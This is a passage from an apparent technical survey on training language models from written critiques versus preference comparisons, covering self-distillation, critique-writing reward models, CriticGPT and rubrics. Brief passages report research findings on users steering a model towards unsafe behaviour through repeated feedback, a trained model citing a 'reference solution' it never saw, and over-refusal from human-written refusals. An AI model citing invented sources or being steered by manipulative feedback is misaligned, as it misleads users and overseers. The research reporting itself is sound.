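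π(second attempt | original prompt) / π(second attempt | prompt with critique)

For a long text, this weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences build up. If the ratio averages 0.99 per token in one 100-token answer and 0.95 in another, the weights are about 0.37 and 0.006. The first answer then counts about 60 times as much as the second, and a handful of answers can dominate the update. Limiting the weights to a narrow range reduces this problem but introduces some bias. RLTF-SD drops the weights altogether because doing so gave more stable training and better results in the experiments.

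The correct weights are also smallest for answers that the model would almost never write unaided. These include the corrections most worth learning, as well as answers that open with phrases like "You're right, I misread the post", which make no sense in a first attempt. Without the weights, the model can learn more from the useful corrections, but it is also more likely to pick up such phrases.

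### Scoring the original attempt

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) needs no second attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the model feedback on its first attempt and have it recompute the probability of each token in that attempt. Each token gets a score:

score = log π(token | prompt, feedback) − log π(token | prompt)

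Both probabilities also depend on the tokens before it. A positive score means the token looks better given the feedback, so training makes it more probable. A negative score means it looks worse, so training makes it less probable. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The scores single out the code that sets the end of the range and have little effect on most of the rest.

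Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply the method to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as the feedback. In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains that they had asked for YES or NO only. The probabilities below are invented:

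| Token in the reply | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| "water" | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| "is" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "wet" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The comma gets almost all of the blame because the reply should have ended there. Once the model has written "YES, water", the rest of the sentence follows naturally whether or not the model has seen the complaint.

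SDPO can also score tokens that the model could have written but didn't. If the probability of stopping after "YES" is 0.30 without the complaint and 0.95 with it, stopping gets a score of +1.15, and training moves probability from the comma to stopping. Scalar-reward methods are much less precise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common one, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, then applies the difference to every token in the answer. If this reply had scored below average, GRPO would have penalised "YES" as much as the comma.

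Critiques have opposite effects in SDPO and CUT. In CUT, the model is supposed to write an output that matches the critique, so a true critique makes the faulty token more probable. That token becomes less probable in SDPO, where the prompt asks the model to solve the problem correctly using the feedback. The effect depends on both what the critique says and how the prompt presents it. If a model misinterpreted its task, it could train on signals with the wrong sign.

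The scores come from minimising a standard distillation loss:

loss = sum over positions of KL(π(· | prompt) ‖ π(· | prompt, feedback))

The trainer holds the teacher, the second distribution, fixed during each update because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Between updates, the teacher can change slowly as the student improves. Hübotter and colleagues found that a slowly changing teacher did slightly better than a frozen one on programming problems, while a teacher that copied the current student made training unstable.

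In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the feedback isn't always a critique. If another attempt at the same problem has succeeded, the teacher sees that solution. It sees the error message from the failed attempt only when no solution is available. Much of the signal can therefore come from correct answers, and SDPO's results are only partly evidence about written feedback. (*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses problems that the model rarely solves by also giving the teacher a written reflection on the failure and a collection of earlier lessons.)

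SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and its advantage over GRPO grew with model size in the newer Qwen3 family. Combining the two methods' scores helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. These models had at most eight billion parameters, so today's leading models should be far better at reading feedback.

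Users' messages are a less reliable source of feedback than error messages, since many have nothing to do with the quality of the previous reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined some examples and found that unrelated messages produced scores close to zero. In one, a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, and training on that exchange would have left the model almost unchanged. But SDPO can't distinguish good feedback from bad when the message is relevant. The researchers warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour by repeatedly giving feedback that encourages it.

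### Revising text instead of weights

Critiques can also improve a system without training. The simplest way is to have the model revise its answer after reading a critique, but this improves only that answer, and each revision takes more computation. Revising the prompt has a more lasting effect. If critics keep pointing out that summaries leave out the poster's question, a model can add an instruction to include it, which can improve every later summary.

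Feedback Descent, which Yoonho Lee, Joseph Boen and Chelsea Finn introduced in 2025, repeatedly revises a text using written feedback and uses pairwise comparisons to decide which versions to keep. The model's weights stay fixed. Song and colleagues included it as a baseline and found that it did well at story writing but barely improved accuracy on logic puzzles. A better prompt can convey what people want but may not give the model an ability it lacks.

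Hübotter and colleagues also trained a model on a single hard programming problem, updating its weights after each failed attempt instead of adding the growing history of errors to its prompt. Error messages can be useful from the first failure, whereas GRPO can't learn until an attempt succeeds because its advantages are all zero before then.

### What each method needs

The methods make different demands on the trainer.

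| Method | A model that can already use critiques | A score or label for each output | New outputs during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | Yes, to write refinements | A way to choose among refinements | Refinements |
| Forward prediction | No | No | No |
| RLTF-FM | Not for predicting critiques | Scalar reward | First and second attempts |
| Hindsight conditioning | No, training teaches this | No | No |
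| CUT | Yes, to find faulty tokens | Good/bad label | No |
| RLTF-SD | Yes, to write second attempts | Scalar reward | First and second attempts |
| SDPO | Yes, to rescore tokens | Optional | First attempts, or logged replies |
| Feedback Descent | Yes, to revise text | Pairwise comparisons | Revised texts, but no training |

Forward prediction, hindsight conditioning and CUT can all reuse a fixed collection of critiques, so they suit a trainer who has paid people to write a few thousand. The RLTF methods need a critique of each new failed attempt, and people could not write nearly that many. Song and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter model write the critiques for an eight-billion-parameter learner. SDPO doesn't need critiques written for it when error messages or users' replies are already available.

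The RLTF methods still need a scalar reward. For mathematics, an automatic check can supply it, but summaries would need a reward model or an AI judge, which brings back the risk of optimising for a faulty score. SDPO can train without a scalar reward, but then nothing checks the teacher's predictions against the quality of the result.

### Failures of self-distillation

Several papers from 2026 report that self-distillation can make a model worse. Most of the failures occurred when the teacher saw a full solution, so they are only indirect evidence about teachers that see critiques.

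One problem is that a teacher who knows the answer has no reason to hesitate. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" in a seven-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems. The average answer contained 183 of them when the model worked alone, and nine when it had a full solution in front of it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other:

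| Training data | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% |
| 800 correct answers written alone | 51.0% |
| 800 correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% |

Every training answer was correct, so the damage must have come from the way the model wrote them. A confident, direct style suits a model that has seen the solution, but a model working without it needs to question its steps and go back when one fails. SDPO caused a similar decline, of about 40% on the same test. To check the explanation, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO while penalising ten words that express uncertainty. Its performance also fell, but by less.

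These results seem to conflict with SDPO's success in chemistry and programming, where it produced shorter and more accurate answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of problems. The chemistry questions were of six main types, and the programming experiments trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems, with some of the test cases hidden during training. The mathematics data contained 14,000 problems, and the model was tested on different ones. Hesitation wastes time on familiar problems but is useful on new ones. In mathematics, updating the teacher, even slowly, also made the results worse, because the updates passed the student's increased confidence on to the teacher.

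Models can also learn to refer to information they don't have. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a teacher that saw reference solutions. The model began to justify its steps by citing a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. It did this more often as training went on, while its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell.

Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into two parts:

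self-distillation loss = loss the student can remove + information that only the teacher has

Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, one that starts by factorising and one that starts by drawing a graph. The teacher always follows whichever solution it has been shown. The student doesn't see that solution, so its best policy is to give each a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is then ln 2, or 0.69, however long it trains. At that point the updates average to zero, but each one still moves the student towards one of the solutions. Once the student has learned everything useful, these movements dominate, and it starts to encode guesses about the hidden solutions.

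*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing even from a perfect teacher. In its example, the student flips a fair coin several times and succeeds only if every flip is the same. With ten flips, this happens once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt, copies the result of the last flip into every position, and always succeeds. But averaged over many attempts, the teacher recommends heads and tails equally often at every position. The student already does this, so it learns nothing. *DOPD* (2026) reports a less extreme version in practice, which it calls the "privilege illusion". Giving extra information only to the teacher produced small early gains, followed by a decline.

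A model can also become more accurate and less varied at the same time. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews research on self-distillation in mathematics and cites an experiment in which an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher had seen correct answers sampled from the student, so common solutions became more common and rare ones began to disappear.

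Researchers have proposed several remedies. Yang and colleagues use the scalar reward to determine whether each token should become more or less probable, and the teacher only to determine by how much. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) treats the teacher's answer as preferred to the student's, instead of matching the teacher's probabilities. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the extra information only to the network that estimates future reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, but those conditions exclude critiques written after the attempt, which self-distillation can use.

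Critiques may be safer than solutions because they reveal less of the answer. Robert and Qader rank error feedback among the least risky kinds of information to show a teacher, though they note that their evidence is incomplete. In the one direct comparison they cite, a teacher with "step-aligned critiques" produced a student about five points more accurate than one with reference solutions. But those critiques copied the student's correct steps and rewrote the wrong ones, so they were really corrections. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a less favourable result, using a 120-billion-parameter model to write fast code for graphics processors. SDPO scored 26.3% when the teacher saw feedback from running the code and 30.4% when it saw only the prompt. The paper suggests that feedback added little because the task already had a detailed numerical reward. The feedback may also have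 been harder to use because the teacher saw the results of running the student's code but not the code itself.

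## The case for combining the two, and current practice

A critique can show how to repair summary C of the flatmate post, but it takes a comparison to determine whether the repaired version is better than summary A. Because a comparison can't produce anything better than the two summaries it ranks, researchers who combine the two methods use language to find or explain better outputs and comparisons to rank them. Scheurer and colleagues got their best summaries by combining ILF with a reward model trained on comparisons.

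Natural language can enter preference training through a rewritten output, the reward model's reasoning, notes for a human judge, or instructions to an AI judge.

### Training on a draft and its refinement

ILF fine-tunes the model on the refinement and throws the draft away. But the draft is an example of what the critic objected to, so a trainer can keep both and record the refinement as the winner of a comparison:

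- Rejected: "Flatmate leaving with three weeks' notice and the landlord refuses to take a replacement. Does she still owe rent?"
- Chosen: "Flatmate leaving with three weeks' notice and the landlord will accept a replacement. Does she still owe rent?"

With DPO, such a pair shows where the fault is, because every token before "refuses" appears in both texts after the same words and its contribution to the loss cancels. Suppose training raises the probability of "will" at that point from 0.2 to 0.3, lowers that of "refuses" from 0.4 to 0.2, and changes nothing else. At β = 1, the implied reward gap grows from 0 to ln 1.5 − ln 0.5, or 1.10, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers the refinement rises from 50% to 75%. Summaries A and B differ from the third word onwards, so that pair shows little about which difference mattered.

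In *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization* (2025), Hu, Koppula and colleagues at Apple used a model's critiques and refinements of its own summaries to reduce claims that the source text doesn't support. The method needs neither a stronger teacher model nor extra revision each time someone asks for a summary.

The critique can also come from a user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its replies using users' comments on them. The researchers knew of no public collection of real conversations about hard reasoning problems, so they simulated users who pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong without correcting it. Another version of the method sampled 64 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model.

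The trainer assumes that the refinement in each pair is better than the original without anyone having compared them, but GPT-3's refinements addressed the critique's main point only about half the time. A judge or reward model can check each pair before training, but that brings back the judgement that the trainer hoped to avoid.

The chosen text should also be something the model might plausibly write. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of building safety pairs, both of which use the model's ordinary answer to an unsafe request as the rejected text. When the chosen text was a refusal written by a person, the model refused too often and lost other abilities, because it was unlikely to produce that wording itself. It learned to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects when the chosen text was a refusal it had written under a special instruction. This favours refinements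 over human-written ideal answers, since a refinement usually keeps most of the model's own wording.

### Reward models that write a critique first

A standard reward model has to do all of its reasoning about a summary in a single pass through the network before it outputs a score. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) had the reward model write a critique and then use it to predict the score. For summary C, it might write "The post says the landlord will accept a replacement, so this is wrong" before giving a low score. The output is still a scalar reward, so the rest of the RLHF procedure can stay the same. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response, the critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one.

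A bad critique can do more harm than having none. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) reports the accuracy of seven-billion-parameter reward models that trained on comparisons with critiques from different models added:

| Source of the critiques | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 49.3% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
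| Llama 2 70B Chat | 65.6% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.0% | 62.7% | 75.0% |

With the weakest critic, the reward model did worse than guessing on all three tests. The same critiques hardly affected a 35-billion-parameter reward model, presumably because it could judge the responses well enough to discount bad critiques. The critics in this table are now several generations old.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* trains a reward model without a separate critic. The model generates its own critiques, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model then learns to write critiques and predict scores at the same time.

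In a more recent test from the chip maker NVIDIA, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on the same human comparisons. The table gives the best result on each of two tests of how well a model picks the better response. The two results in the same row sometimes come from different models.

| Type of reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
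| Score only | 82.4% | 73.7% |
| Critique, then score | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| Average score over 32 critiques | 85.5% | 78.6% |

The gain may not all come from the critiques. The researchers first tried to train a critique-writing model from the Llama model they had used for scoring. That failed, so they switched to a different model that had already learned to reason at length. The critiques also took over 100 times as much computation per judgement, or over 3,200 times as much for 32 judgements. Reinforcement learning runs the reward model on every sampled output, and Wang and colleagues considered critique-writing models much less practical for that use.

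Such a model can make the right choice after a worthless critique, because there are only two options. Suppose it generates a critique containing the false claim that summary A mentions the lease, and picks A for that reason. If the annotator also picked A, training that checks only the choice will reward the false claim.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to prevent this. They had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. A strong language model turned each human critique into a short list of points that a good critique should make, and a smaller model learned to write such lists for the other 48,000 comparisons. A checking model then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique, which gets the score:

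q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With two matched, one missing and one incorrect, q is 4/7, or 0.57. Getting a point wrong lowers q more than leaving it out. The reward is 1 + λq if the model chooses the right response and 0 if it doesn't, where λ sets how much the critique counts. If all of the model's attempts on a pair are wrong, it tries again after being shown the list and the marks, but not which response people preferred.

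The table shows average accuracy over seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for the right choice | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Same, plus reward for similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Reducing the critiques to one similarity score gave almost no improvement over comparisons alone, while keeping each critique's points separate gave an improvement of about three percentage points. For the Gemma model, rewarding the critique as well as the choice cut the share of correct choices based on unreliable critiques from 26% to 17%.

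The benefit carried over when Li and colleagues used each reward model to train a four-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult requests, rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the reward model trained only on choices, and to 21.4 with EnGRICH. Some of the improvement may come from the strong model that wrote the lists, since the choice-only baseline had no such help. Results improved as the number of human critiques rose from zero to 12,000, but each added critique also came with another list from the strong model.

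### Showing critiques to human judges

Critiques can also go to the person making the judgement, on the idea that checking a fault is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story about a quiet king that ends by naming him "Minecraft Steve". A model asked to describe the setting answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The model's critique of this answer was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A judge who missed the last line of the story can confirm this in seconds.

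People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could consult model-written critiques, and 50% more of the flaws that writers had deliberately hidden in misleading summaries. Most of the extra flaws came directly from the critiques. But the larger models could apparently detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques, so a judge can't conclude that a summary is sound just because the model didn't criticise it.

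OpenAI then tried this on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, and used comparisons to do it:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered program. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell which critiques had caught it.
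3. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and PPO trained the critic to increase the reward.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT produced by itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Reviewers working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were more complete than those of reviewers working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

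The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Reviewers re-examined the answers in which the critic reported a problem, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers for the first group. Confident but mistaken critiques could also have led some reviewers to give lower ratings.

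McAleese and colleagues say the ideal evaluation would train one policy on judgements made with critiques and another on judgements made without them, but they considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, and warned that critics might introduce consistent new errors that would make it worse. The case for using critiques anyway is that outputs keep getting harder for people to judge. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a forum post about the 2022 experiment, calls this sort of help a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful AI systems.

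### Principles and rubrics

People can also use language to tell an AI judge what to look for. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, people write a list of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own outputs according to them (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*). The trainer fine-tunes the model on the revisions, as in ILF. The model then compares pairs of outputs according to a principle, and its choices are used to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. Given the principle "Choose the summary that agrees with the post", the model would prefer A to C. In the original experiments, the AI made the comparisons for harmlessness, while people still made those for helpfulness. The method needs much less human labelling, but as Guruprakash and Krithika point out, the result depends on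 the quality of the principles.

A principle covers many prompts, while a rubric usually lists the requirements for one. A rubric for the flatmate post might look like this, with the refinement from above as a fourth candidate:

| Requirement | A | B | C | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the question about the rent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| States nothing false | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
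| Mentions the shared lease | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions that the landlord will accept a replacement | No | No | No | Yes |
| Score | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The trainer can use the scores directly as rewards or turn them back into comparisons. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) turns them into comparisons, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and training on the pair with DPO. Here, that would pair the refinement with C. The method drops pairs with equal scores. It also drops pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, which makes it harder for the model to learn just to write longer or shorter responses.

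The annotator preferred A because she cared more about the question than the lease, but the rubric weights them equally and gives A and B the same score. Comparisons can correct the weights without anyone having to specify them. If people keep choosing summaries like A over summaries like B, the question deserves more weight.

Some qualities are also hard to state as requirements. *Index SLM Technical Report* finds that preference learning helps most on tasks where a judge can tell better from worse but can't list the criteria, as in open-ended writing. This suggests using rubrics for requirements that people can write down and comparisons for other qualities.

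Models can write the principles too. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own scoring principles. People then don't have to write principles for every kind of task, but they also lose a chance to say what they want.

### HelpSteer3: comparisons, critiques and edits

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data contain critiques, edits and preference comparisons for largely the same material, so they show what each adds. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes the comparisons.

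| Part | Amount | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 40,476 pairs | Chose the better response, said by how much, and gave a reason in a sentence or two |
| Critiques | 81,642 responses | Wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful the response was |
| Edits | 14,461 responses | Rewrote the response using other people's critiques |
| Good and bad edits | 3,274 responses | Supplied edits that followed the critiques and edits that didn't |

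Three to five people judged each item. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped items on which even those three were far apart. This filtering partly explains the high agreement they report for the comparisons (a weighted kappa of 0.89).

The bad edits began as a mistake early in the project, when many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they personally disliked, often by deleting text. The researchers had those responses edited again, then used the good and bad versions as comparisons. They also added pairs in which the rejected "edit" was an unchanged copy of the response. An editing model trained only to imitate human edits had left about 30% of responses unchanged, probably because most words in a human edit match the original. After reinforcement learning on the comparisons, it stopped returning responses unchanged.

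In the full system, one model drafts responses, a second writes critiques, a third edits, and a reward model picks the winner. The researchers tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests with an AI judge:

| Procedure | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|
| One draft | 85.0 |
| One draft, edited with critiques | 87.0 |
| Best of 16 drafts | 88.5 |
| Best of 8 drafts, each edited with about 16 useful critiques | 91.0 |

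The last two procedures generate about the same amount of text, so comparing them is fair. The comparison favours the combination, though the margins of error are between one and one and a half points. With a newer model picking the winner, the system reached 92.7. In a small check, people judged 16 of 44 responses from the full system better than the original model's single drafts, seven worse and 21 about the same. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time.

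Critiques helped only on hard requests. On Arena Hard, an editing model trained with critiques scored 86.4, one trained without them scored 84.5, and the original drafts scored 85.0. On AlpacaEval, which has much easier requests, the model trained without critiques did better, scoring 67.4 compared with 64.4.

Fine-tuning can also build these gains into a model's weights. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the system's final responses, which raised its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8. Reinforcement learning on the human comparisons alone achieved nearly all of that improvement, raising the same model to 87.0 on the same test, even though the fine-tuned version had also learned from a system built on a stronger model.

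### What developers train on now

Developers use the phrase "preference data" for pairs that a person compared and for pairs that no person ever saw. A report that mentions DPO or a reward model therefore doesn't establish that human comparisons were involved. Four signals need separating:

| Signal | What makes the judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | A person | The 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3 |
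| Model-made comparison | A reward model or AI judge | The writing pairs for Index SLM |
| Rubric | A model with a list of requirements | The points in EnGRICH |
| Automatic check | A program | Rewards for correct mathematics and code at DeepSeek |

*Index SLM Technical Report*, from July 2026, shows how a developer can mix sources of preference pairs. The team built over 100,000 pairs for DPO, covering writing, instruction-following and safety, and only some of them came from human comparisons. For writing, an in-house reward model scored sampled responses, and the team assembled pairs from the scores. People constructed and labelled the instruction-following pairs. In the safety pairs, the chosen text was always the refusal, so they needed no judge.

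Open models show what a preference stage contributes. The developers of Olmo 3 released one version of the model after supervised fine-tuning and another after DPO. Kleine Buening and colleagues needed both as starting points for their work on self-distillation, and measured the seven-billion-parameter versions:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 34.3 | 50.4 |
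| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Hard prompts (ArenaHard-v2) | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 23.7 | 28.4 |

The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares open-ended answers, and there was no gain on IFEval, where a program can check whether the model followed the instruction. This is roughly what one would expect if comparisons suit open-ended answers and automatic checks suit instructions that a program can verify, although these figures don't show whether people or models supplied the preferences.

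Chinese developers also use several signals. *HelpSteer3-Preference* lists DeepSeek's and Qwen's models and Meta's Llama among the leading open-weight models trained partly with RLHF. It adds that the work on automatically checked rewards for mathematics, logic and programming still stressed that other tasks need human feedback, since no program can check whether a story is engaging.

The public evidence is patchier for the largest American companies. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) called human comparisons a key part of the RLHF behind ChatGPT and said the company was starting to use models like CriticGPT in its labelling process, but it describes models that are now several generations old. Anthropic has published its work on Constitutional AI, which Guruprakash and Krithika list as the notable feature of the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, also now old. In May 2025, Wang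 and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, and took this as a sign that human judgement remained valuable even to companies with the strongest models. That inference is reasonable, but annotation can mean writing demonstrations, critiques or rubrics as well as comparing outputs, and their examples don't include Google.

None of this establishes what share of the comparisons used to train current OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models comes from people. Even an exact share could understate people's influence, because a reward model trained on 40,000 human comparisons can label millions of new pairs. People might make under 1% of the comparisons and still determine most of what the language model learns from them.

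## How much a comparison and a critique each tell the learner

The argument for critiques starts from how little information a single comparison provides. Song and colleagues call the usual training signal "unreasonably uninformative" because the trainer gets one bit per attempt, whether from a pass/fail reward or a preference label. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is correct. A comparison that allows no ties and doesn't record how strong the preference is has only two possible results, so it carries at most one bit.

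Annotators' mistakes lower the figure. When two of Scheurer and colleagues' annotators compared the same summaries, they agreed 70% of the time. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, and that each annotator picks it with probability a. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.7

This gives a = 0.816, so each annotator is right about 82% of the time. If either summary was equally likely to be the better one, the label carries:

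1 − H(0.816) = 0.31 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the remaining uncertainty about an answer that is right with probability p. With these numbers, about three labels give as much information as one error-free comparison.

This is a rough estimate, since the 70% comes from 17 annotators and only ten posts. The calculation also assumes that annotators err independently, and equally often on every pair and in both directions. If they all tend to choose the longer summary even when it is worse, they will agree without being right, and a label carries less than 0.31 bits. If everyone is right on 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest, agreement is still 70%, but a label carries only 0.12 bits, or 0.40 on average for a trainer who can tell the easy pairs from the hard ones. The assumption of equal error rates fits better with another result. The annotators matched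 the researchers' own choices 81% of the time, which is about what one would expect under that assumption if the researchers were nearly always right. If people disagree because their tastes differ, no summary is "better" for everyone, and a label reflects one annotator's taste more than people's preferences in general.

### Why a long critique isn't necessarily informative

The critiques in the same dataset averaged 20 tokens. Specifying 20 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 312 bits, but almost none of that would help a trainer. English is predictable, so a real critique contains fewer bits, and much of that information only determines the wording. "The landlord has agreed to a replacement, so 'refuses' is wrong" and "Wrong about the landlord, who will take someone new" share few words but require the same change. A critique's usefulness depends on how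 far it narrows down what the person might want, or what a good output might be, and how much of that the learner can extract.

Scheurer and colleagues report that 77% of the critiques were mainly about coverage, 16% about accuracy, 5% about coherence and 2% about something else. A learner that couldn't predict the type of fault in advance, and learned only that from the critique, would get about 1.0 bits, over three times as much as from a comparison. The true figure could be lower, because annotators may disagree about which fault matters most, or much higher, because a critique normally also names the missing or mistaken detail.

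How much a learner gets from feedback also depends on what it already knows, which is why critiques helped the weaker of the two models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested much more than the stronger one. Some learners also fail to apply useful information. Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of sampling answers to make models more responsive to feedback, but the improvements were modest.

A training method can also fail to use some of the information in a critique. Song and colleagues replaced their critiques with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well, so it had been using the content of the critiques. But when they used ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, full critiques improved first attempts at one kind of logic puzzle barely more than the single sentence did.

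### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a framework that covers both kinds of feedback. They treat any feedback as a choice that the person made from a set of options, and the learner asks which reward functions would make that choice likely. The framework has three parts:

- The *choice set* contains everything the person could have chosen.
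- The *grounding function* translates each option into behaviour that the learner can score.
- The *choice model* makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × the average reward of that behaviour). A high β describes a reliable person, and β = 0 describes one who chooses at random.

In a comparison, the options are the two outputs on the screen, which need no translation, and the choice model becomes the Bradley–Terry model. In language, the options are the things the person could have said. "Avoid the rug" translates into every route that doesn't cross the rug. The learner can also infer something from what the person didn't say. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay put.

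Jeon and colleagues discuss instructions, but the same approach works for critiques if each one is mapped to the versions of the output that fix the fault it describes. For the flatmate post, suppose the annotator cares about three things: keeping the question about the rent, getting the facts right, and mentioning the lease. She always puts the most important one first. The learner has this information but not her order, so there are six candidate reward functions.

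A labeler prefers summary A, which keeps the question but omits the lease, to summary B, which keeps the lease but omits the question. Both are accurate. Summary C misreports the landlord and omits the lease, and she criticizes only the error about the landlord. She could have criticized the omission instead, so she would apparently rather have C with the landlord corrected than C with the lease added.

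| Order of importance | Fits choosing A over B | Fits criticising "refuses" in C |
|---|---|---|
| Question, accuracy, lease | Yes | Yes |
| Question, lease, accuracy | Yes | No |
| Accuracy, question, lease | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy, lease, question | No | Yes |
| Lease, question, accuracy | No | No |
| Lease, accuracy, question | No | No |

The comparison eliminates three of the six candidates, which provides one bit. The eleven-word critique also provides one bit, because C had only two faults for her to choose between. If C had also dropped the question, the same complaint would have left only the two orders that begin with accuracy, providing about 1.6 bits. If the false claim had been C's only fault, the learner would have learned nothing about her priorities from the complaint. The complaint would still have helped a learner that hadn't noticed the contradiction, so critiques can be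 useful even when the learner already knows what people want.

Real annotators make mistakes, so their answers shift probabilities instead of eliminating candidates. If an annotator is right 82% of the time and picks A, each of the three orders consistent with her choice has a probability of 27%, and each of the other three has 6%.

Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may guess wrongly when it can't observe the choice set. If the annotator never noticed that C omits the lease, her complaint about the landlord is no evidence that she cares less about the lease, but the learner would still rule out three candidates. Comparisons reduce this risk because both options are on the screen, though she can still overlook a difference between them.

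### What the theory of language feedback assumes

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that tries one action after another and never sees its reward, only a written response. A hidden hypothesis, such as a description of what a user likes, determines both. They make three main assumptions:

- The learner can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
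- The learner can tell how well a hypothesis fits the feedback it has received.
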